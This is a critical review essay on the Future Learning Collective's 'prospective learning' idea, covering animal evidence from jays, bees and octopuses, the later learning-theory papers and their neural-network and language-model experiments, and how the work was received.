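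This makes the stress explanation unlikely, though the experiment tested only one of the model's four main predictions and did not measure stress directly. The result doesn't establish foresight either, since a jay could learn to move whatever it hid while another bird was present without imagining a thief. Results from a related species are weaker. *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* reports experiments with set-ups very similar to earlier ones, which found no sign that the birds combined information about what an onlooker could see and which food it wanted.

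### Storing breakfast

The Collective also writes that scrub-jays stop storing food in places where the weather spoils it. In the experiment, the researchers themselves spoiled one type of food, and the birds stopped storing that type. Amodio, Brea and colleagues point out in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future* (2021) that this need not involve foresight. A bird that digs up something inedible can connect the result with what it did earlier and act differently next time.

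A 2007 experiment avoids this problem and is better evidence than the jay studies in the survey. For six days, scrub-jays spent each morning in one of two compartments. One always had food, and the other had none for the first two hours. Then, one evening, the researchers let the birds store food in both compartments for the first time, and the birds stored more in the one that had been empty early in the morning. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different food, and the birds stored in each compartment the food it lacked. They had only one chance to store food, so they couldn't have learned from the results of earlier storing.

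But they may just have tended to store each food where they had not found it before, as the psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested. Such a habit would make sense in the wild, since spreading each food widely protects it from thieves that take only one kind of food. Amodio and colleagues designed a test to separate this habit from planning. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation while food came and went every other day, so a bird planning for the coming days should store food in different places from a bird compensating for past shortages. In the second of two experiments, with six birds, the best explanation was that the jays had no preference among the compartments (probability 0.72), compared with 0.16 for compensation and 0.002 for planning.

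Nicola Clayton worked on both the 2007 experiment and this one, so the result did not come from opponents of the earlier work. This experiment used a different species, though, and the birds had to keep track of a schedule that wild jays are unlikely to meet. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* adds that Canada jays did not store food where they expected no breakfast, and that some findings on animal planning have failed to replicate. The evidence that scrub-jays plan for breakfast therefore rests mainly on the 2007 experiment.

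Instinct plays a part in food-storing, since scrub-jays with no suitable food will hide stones. Lind leaves food-storing out of the associative model because it probably depends on genetic specialisation. The Collective can accept a role for instinct more easily than a psychologist looking for foresight can, because it counts inborn biases as one of its four capabilities. But an instinct for hiding food is weak evidence that an animal can prepare for other kinds of change.

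### One capacity or several?

Bees are arthropods, octopuses are molluscs, and jays and apes are vertebrates. These groups diverged about 500 million years ago. The Collective concludes that prospective learning is either an ancient capacity with a shared mechanism in the nervous system, or one that evolved several times with different mechanisms. If it is ancient, researchers could study it in bees and expect to find something similar in people. If it evolved several times, there is more than one way to build it, and engineers might not have to copy a brain.

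Both options depend on the bee, the octopus and the jay doing the same thing, which the survey doesn't establish. These animals clearly all learn things that turn out to be useful later, but that is true of all useful learning. Lind notes that most vertebrates and invertebrates are capable of both main forms of associative learning, which would by itself explain much of the similarity. The Collective describes the bees' learning of flower colours as associative, yet its summary table lists learning statistical associations under *retrospective* learning.

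The other capabilities have the same problem. The survey's evidence for curiosity even includes a roundworm with a few hundred neurons that explores new surroundings. If that counts as curiosity, finding curiosity in an ape is little evidence of how the ape prepares for the future. For causal understanding, the Collective cites animals that can infer a link from A to C after learning the links from A to B and from B to C. But such a link need not be causal. An animal that infers in this way that A outranks C has learned an order, and A's rank doesn't cause C's.

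The survey is therefore compatible with a third possibility, that animals have a collection of separate abilities that happen to help with the future. This seems the most likely reading of the evidence so far. The stronger claim that animals have only associative learning does not follow. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* reviews that claim and gives counterexamples, such as inexperienced chicks that get around a barrier by first moving away from what they want.

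### The experiments nobody had done

The Collective admits in version 1 that cognitive scientists had not yet run careful experiments to measure prospective learning as a whole. Even its parts were poorly measured. The Collective knew of few studies on how much an old skill helps people or other animals with a new task, and of none on how much a new skill improves an old one.

It proposes experiments that would test each capability:

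- For continual learning, animals would face a sequence of tasks, some of which come back later, so that researchers could measure the effects in both directions.
- For constraints, researchers would look at what an animal assumes at the start, instead of how well it does after hundreds of trials.
- For curiosity, a task would contain information that is useless now and useful only in a later task.
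- For causal understanding, a task would contain misleading correlations, as in Simpson's paradox, where a pattern in the totals reverses within each group.

Suppose a rat can press a left or a right lever in either of two rooms. The left lever gives a reward more often in both, 90% of the time against 80% in the rich room and 30% against 20% in the poor room. The experimenter then arranges the training so that 80 of 100 right presses happen in the rich room and 80 of 100 left presses happen in the poor one. The right lever gives 68 rewards and the left gives 42. The rat will prefer the right lever if it only counts rewards per lever, but will press the left one if it takes the room into account.

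The Collective also suggests video games as a common test for animals and AI, since researchers have trained both monkeys and rats to play them. These proposals could help settle whether prospective learning is a single capacity. If it is, animals that do well on one of the four tests should tend to do well on the others. But an animal could pass all four using different mechanisms, so researchers would also need to compare the mechanisms.

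### The bee, GPT-3 and the shortcut through language

A bee has fewer than a million neurons and fewer than 10 billion synapses, the connections between them. The Collective compares it with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 has more than 100 billion adjustable connections, yet the Collective claims that it fails at similar associative learning. The Collective doesn't describe any test that GPT-3 failed. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper it cites for GPT-3, reports that the model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. The bee does have one advantage, because it remembers the flower the next day, while GPT-3 lost what it had picked up from the examples as soon as they left its input.

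The Collective also argues that prospective learning is "much more fundamental than human intellect" because it evolved hundreds of millions of years earlier. But an ability's age is a poor guide to whether AI needs it. Digestion, for example, is older still, and AI doesn't need it. Evolution reached human intellect through animal learning, which shows that this route works but doesn't rule out others. The Collective partly concedes this when it calls it an open question whether AI could skip the animal stage and go straight to complex language.

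Researchers have since built language models, which learn first from human writing, without having to build an artificial bee beforehand. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The day after its release, the communities that develop Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A defender of the Collective could say that the models borrowed their abilities from people, who are animals and learn as animals do. That is true, and learning from human writing let the models acquire those abilities without researchers first having to reproduce animal learning.

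Mathematics suits such a learner unusually well, because a theorem doesn't change while someone works on it and a computer can check every attempt. Ordinary research is closer to what the Collective had in mind, and the models are weaker at it. In November 2026 Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. This looks like a shortage of curiosity in the Collective's sense, but engineers may not have to build animal learning first to fix it. The models may learn to make second attempts through more training, as they learned mathematics.

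## From position paper to learning theory, and how it was received

Within eighteen months, the Future Learning Collective dropped the four capabilities and nearly all mention of animals from its paper, and instead tried to define exactly what it would mean to learn a changing world. Version 2, subtitled "Principled Extrapolation to the Future", has 42 authors, down from 63. Ashwin De Silva of Johns Hopkins and Rahul Ramesh of the University of Pennsylvania are listed first. Pratik Chaudhari, also of Pennsylvania, replaced Verstynen and Kording as corresponding author alongside Vogelstein, though both remained authors. Animals appear only in a few citations and in a closing call for experiments across species.

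### A definition and a conjecture

The Collective modelled its definition on *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, the standard theory of learning from a fixed distribution. A family of problems is PAC-learnable if a single learner, given enough examples from any problem in the family, will probably find a hypothesis almost as good as the best one available. Version 2 replaces the fixed distribution with a sequence of them, one for each time t. The learner sees data up to time t′ and then has to commit itself to a hypothesis for every later time. It succeeds if

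lim 1/(T − t′) ∫ Prob[ |Rₜ(ĥ) − Rₜ(h)| < ε ] dt ≥ 1 − δ

where the integral runs from t′ to T, and T goes to infinity. Here ĥ is the learner's sequence of hypotheses and h is a reference sequence. In words, averaged over the future, the learner's risk must be within ε of the reference's with probability at least 1 − δ. The reference can be the best possible hypothesis at each time (*strong* learning) or one that guesses (*weak* learning).

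This definition has two faults. First, version 2 considers one sequence at a time, whereas PAC learning requires one learner to handle a whole family of problems. A learner that ignores its data and always outputs the right answer for that sequence would meet the definition, so every sequence counts as learnable if the right answer is among the hypotheses allowed. Second, when the reference is guessing, the absolute value requires the learner to do about as badly as guessing, so an excellent learner fails. De Silva and colleagues corrected both faults in 2024.

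The Collective also conjectured that sequences fall into three groups: those that PAC learning can handle, those that only a prospective learner can handle, and those that no learner can handle. It expected the grouping to depend on how complex a sequence is, but proposed no measure of complexity. The abstract emphasises a weaker claim, that some sequences are learnable prospectively but not retrospectively. Two alternating tasks with opposite labels are enough to prove this claim if a retrospective learner is one that settles on a single unchanging hypothesis.

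An unchanging hypothesis performs worse the more the tasks conflict. In one experiment in version 2, points of one category cluster around (1, 1) and points of the other around (−1, −1). Every 500 steps, the centres switch between these positions and (1, −1) and (−1, 1), respectively. The best boundary for each task gives an error of about 8%, but checking only whether the first coordinate is positive works for both tasks, with an error of about 16%. Ignoring time therefore raises the error by about 8 percentage points here, whereas it makes a learner no better than chance when the tasks have opposite labels.

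### The 2024 framework

De Silva, Ramesh, Chaudhari, Vogelstein and two new co-authors worked out the theory in "Learning for a Dynamic Future". They treat the data as a *stochastic process*, a random sequence in which each item may depend on the time and on everything before it. After seeing the data up to time t, the learner outputs an infinite sequence of predictors, one for each time. Its loss is

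future loss = long-run average of ℓ(hₛ(Xₛ), Yₛ) over all times s > t

The *prospective risk* is the expected future loss given the data so far, and the Bayes risk is the lowest prospective risk that any learner with those data could reach. An infinite sequence of predictors is equivalent to one predictor that takes the time as an extra input.

An average over an infinite future gives no weight to any finite part of it. De Silva and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that repeats its last result only 10% of the time. Anyone who has seen the last toss can predict the next one with 90% accuracy. Accuracy falls to 82% for the toss after that, then to 76%, and eventually approaches 50%. The Bayes risk is therefore 50%, just as for a fair coin. Short-range predictions affect the risk only if later losses count for less. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the Bayes risk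 falls to 35.7%.

The main theorem concerns prospective ERM, which chooses the time-varying rule that did best on past data. De Silva and colleagues prove that its risk approaches the Bayes risk under two conditions:

- The set of rules the learner considers, which may grow over time, comes to include rules arbitrarily close to the best.
- A rule's average loss on past data approaches its future loss, for all the rules under consideration at once.

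The condition on losses brings back a form of the assumption that the future resembles the past. The data may change, but a rule's past performance must be a good guide to its future performance. For example, the rule that answers 0 at odd steps and 1 at even steps was wrong on about 20% of the alternating coin's past tosses, and it will be wrong about as often on future ones.

The theorem covers only a finite family of processes. Such families were already learnable by a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, since a learner with a list of the processes could keep updating its beliefs about which was the real one, and its forecasts would approach the right ones. The new result is that picking the rule with the best past performance can also be enough. In a companion theorem, both conditions follow from the existence of a countable list of rules that contains good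 enough ones, but the proof uses the processes' true probabilities, which a learner doesn't know, to decide how fast the set of rules should grow. De Silva and colleagues give a general bound on the amount of data needed only for processes that repeat, where that amount grows at most in proportion to the length of the cycle.

### Teaching a network to tell the time

To implement prospective ERM, the group gave a neural network 50 extra numbers with each input. These were sines and cosines of the time, with periods of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps. In the synthetic test, the network had to report whether a number was positive or negative, and the two labels swapped every 20 steps. The other tests used MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs of ten kinds of object. In these, the network went through four tasks, changing every 10 steps. The tasks used overlapping groups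 of classes and numbered them differently, so a picture from class 4 had the label 4 in one task and 1 in the next.

The group generated 50,000 samples for each image problem and 10,000 for the synthetic one. They trained each learner on the data up to a given time, froze it, and measured its errors on the rest of the sequence. Prospective ERM's error fell to zero on the synthetic tasks and approached the Bayes risk on the images. Guessing would give an error of 50% on the synthetic tasks and 74.2% on the images, where the four tasks have five, four, four and three possible labels.

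All three rival methods did far worse. One retrained on all past data, one updated itself with the latest eight samples, and one was a continual-learning method designed for unannounced changes of task. But none had the time as an input, and each had to make all its future predictions with a single fixed predictor. On the synthetic tasks, any such predictor has an error rate of 50%, as De Silva and colleagues prove. On the image tasks, a predictor that recognised every picture perfectly but ignored the time would still have an error rate of about 35%, if the classes within each task are equally common.

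The comparison therefore confirms that a clock helps in problems where nothing else could. It is much less informative about how prospective ERM compares with a learner that keeps adapting, as two of the competing methods were designed to do. Those two methods have a weakness, though, since their errors jumped at each switch on the synthetic tasks even when they could keep learning.

The clock also suited the tasks unusually well, because both sequences repeat every 40 steps and one of the network's waves has a period of 40. When the group tried the wavelengths from the original transformer, the design behind today's language models, the network did poorly on the MNIST tasks.

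In another test, the task had a 90% chance of switching at every step. Giving the network the time as an extra input brought no advantage, even when later losses counted for less. The latest task was a good predictor of the next, and using it would have cut the discounted error on the synthetic tasks from about 50% to 42%. But time was the network's only extra input, so it had no direct way to use the latest task.

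How a network receives the time matters even more when the world drifts. In the 2025 experiments by Bai and colleagues, waves suited cycles and powers of time suited trends, as expected. An ordinary network that receives powers of time can change its answer only a limited number of times, so it can't alternate forever. Waves repeat the same values and have no long-term direction. The theorem doesn't help a designer choose between them, because it assumes that the learner's candidate rules already include a good enough one. An obvious next step would be to give a network both and test whether it learns to use the right one.

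Bai and colleagues also found that a network trained on each sample only once needed roughly 2,500 samples instead of 250. Gaps and bunching in the data did no harm, and an ensemble of decision trees with the same clock learned faster than the network.

### The test on language models

In the main text of the 2024 paper, De Silva and colleagues write that current large language models fail to learn prospectively. The evidence is in an appendix and comes mainly from Llama-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models. The researchers told each model what kind of process was behind a string of 0s and 1s, showed it up to 100 outcomes, and asked for the 20 most likely next ones. Neither model did better when given more outcomes, even for an ordinary biased coin. The models also could not imitate a coin that lands on 1 three times in four.

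So the models had trouble with random sequences in general, which makes it hard to conclude anything about prospective learning. The authors admit in the appendix that the experiments do not settle the question. The scoring also penalises a reasonable mistake. If a coin shows 1 on 80% of tosses, the best answer is twenty 1s, which will be wrong 20% of the time. A model that instead writes a realistic continuation, with a few 0s mixed in, will be wrong 32% of the time.

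The authors also tried some larger models informally. ChatGPT answered correctly for the biased coin but not for the two harder processes. GPT-4o and Gemini described the right method for the hardest one but did not carry it out. These models are all now badly out of date. A current model can write and run a short program that counts the outcomes at odd and even steps, which is all the alternating coin requires. A better test today would leave out the description of the process, so that the model had to discover the pattern itself.

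### Finding food on a schedule

A learner that only makes predictions has no obvious reason to take the distant future into account. If its predictions don't affect the world and it keeps receiving data, it can work out each answer when it needs it. De Silva and colleagues reply that minimizing future loss forces a learner to model every way the data vary. But in the group's 2026 paper on control, Bai and colleagues concede that when decisions have no effect on the future, "all that matters for the current decision is the instantaneous loss". A long horizon still matters for a system that nobody will retrain or whose actions affect the future.

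In the control paper, an agent chooses how to move along a seven-cell track with two food patches three cells apart. The food dwindles after it appears, so the agent has to leave one patch before the food there runs out. The group's program learns from experience how much food to expect at each place and time, and how much reward tends to follow from being there. At every step it lists all 729 (3⁶) possible sequences of six moves, each of them left, right or stay. It adds up the predicted reward along each sequence and takes the first step of the best one. After 200 steps of random wandering, it needed about 20 more to reach the best possible performance.

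The comparison with the three much slower reinforcement learning algorithms was uneven. The program already has information about where each move leads and uses it to plan, whereas the other three have to learn the value of their moves by trial and error. One of them, PPO, updates its policy only every 512 steps, so the program had finished learning before PPO's first update. PPO and one of the others use neural networks, and the program is roughly four to ten times slower with a neural network than with decision trees.

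The most telling evidence is the group's own finding that the program also learned slowly without its six-step lookahead. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from planning. Reinforcement learning has had methods that plan with a learned model since at least 1990, when Richard Sutton described one. A fair test would give such a method the same clock and knowledge of the track.

The task also involves less control than the paper's title suggests. The food appears and disappears on schedule whatever the agent does, and the agent cannot use it up. Learning the schedule is ordinary prediction with a clock, and the control is a search through the 729 paths.

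Bai and colleagues prove that a version of ERM eventually reaches the best possible performance, but not how much data it needs. The claim of speed therefore rests on this one task, which the theorem doesn't seem to cover. As printed, one of the theorem's conditions requires the discounted reward from now on to approach the discounted reward counted from the start of the agent's life. But the discounted value of waiting at one patch keeps rising and falling with the food cycle, so the two never converge.

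### "Isn't this just...?"

In an appendix to the 2024 paper, De Silva and colleagues compare prospective learning with eight existing approaches. They say that people often mistake it for something familiar, and that the approaches do sound the same when described in English but differ mathematically.

Of the existing approaches, forecasting comes closest to prospective learning. De Silva and colleagues acknowledge that probabilistic forecasting can also predict arbitrarily far ahead, by feeding each forecast into the next, but object that this is prone to numerical errors. That objection is about how well forecasting works and doesn't show that it solves a different problem. They distinguish the two better in a footnote to the experiments, where they note that forecasters usually predict a series from its own past, while a prospective learner may also have to classify a new photograph that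 arrives at a future time. They also accept that recurrent neural networks, which process data in sequence, count as prospective learners if they meet the theorem's conditions, which makes prospective learning more a standard for judging methods than a method of its own.

The theory draws most on Steve Hanneke's 2021 paper "Learning Whenever Learning Is Possible", which worked out when a learner can succeed on data from very general processes if the correct rule stays the same. De Silva and colleagues let the rule change. They write that this makes their proofs quite different from existing ones, but also that the proof of the main theorem builds on Hanneke's work and that the construction behind the companion theorem follows it closely.

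Letting the rule change is a natural extension, since a changing rule becomes a fixed one once time is part of the input. But each moment occurs only once, so past examples alone cannot determine what an arbitrary rule will do next. The learner has to start with a limited set of rules. The complaint that the idea is not new is therefore mostly right, but it is too harsh as a judgment of the theorem.

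In a June 2024 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 189 Joshua Vogelstein*, Vogelstein largely agrees about the idea, saying that the group invented neither the concept nor the phrase and only tried to formalise it. He also traces the work to a DARPA programme on lifelong machine learning. The methods in that programme detected a change of task only after making mistakes, and the group realised that a learner could avoid those mistakes if the changes were predictable.

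### Who has taken it up

The theory has passed peer review several times. The Future Learning Collective published version 2 at the Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents in August 2023. De Silva and colleagues presented the 2024 paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in machine learning, and Bai and colleagues published the control paper at a conference on learning and control in June 2026.

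In June 2026, the University at Buffalo's research portal listed three citations of version 2 in Scopus, a database that mainly covers journals and conference proceedings. The group's own papers from 2024, 2025 and 2026 all cite version 2, so they could account for all three citations.

Vogelstein's lab at Johns Hopkins produced all of those later papers, the first two with Chaudhari's lab at Pennsylvania. Only four of the 42 people listed on version 2 appear on any of them: De Silva, Ramesh, Chaudhari and Vogelstein. Kording says that he, Verstynen and Vogelstein spent about three years trying to define the idea, and he credits the two labs with the precise formulation. Sixty-three people signed the proposal, many of them neuroscientists, but a small group of machine-learning researchers now develops it.

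In the interview, Vogelstein acknowledged that version 2 had no "particularly compelling theoretical results" but was optimistic about the idea. Vogelstein predicted that within five to seven years, between 2029 and 2031, essentially all AI would use the principles of prospective learning, and called this prediction "somewhat obnoxious". It will be hard to tell whether it comes true, because Vogelstein also told Brain Inspired that transformers are already "kind of onto this idea" and that almost everyone may be working on the problem in one way or another. If that work counts, the prediction was nearly true when Vogelstein made it. If the prediction means that AI developers will adopt the group's framework, they would have to find it useful on something harder than a repeating sequence of tasks or a seven-cell track.
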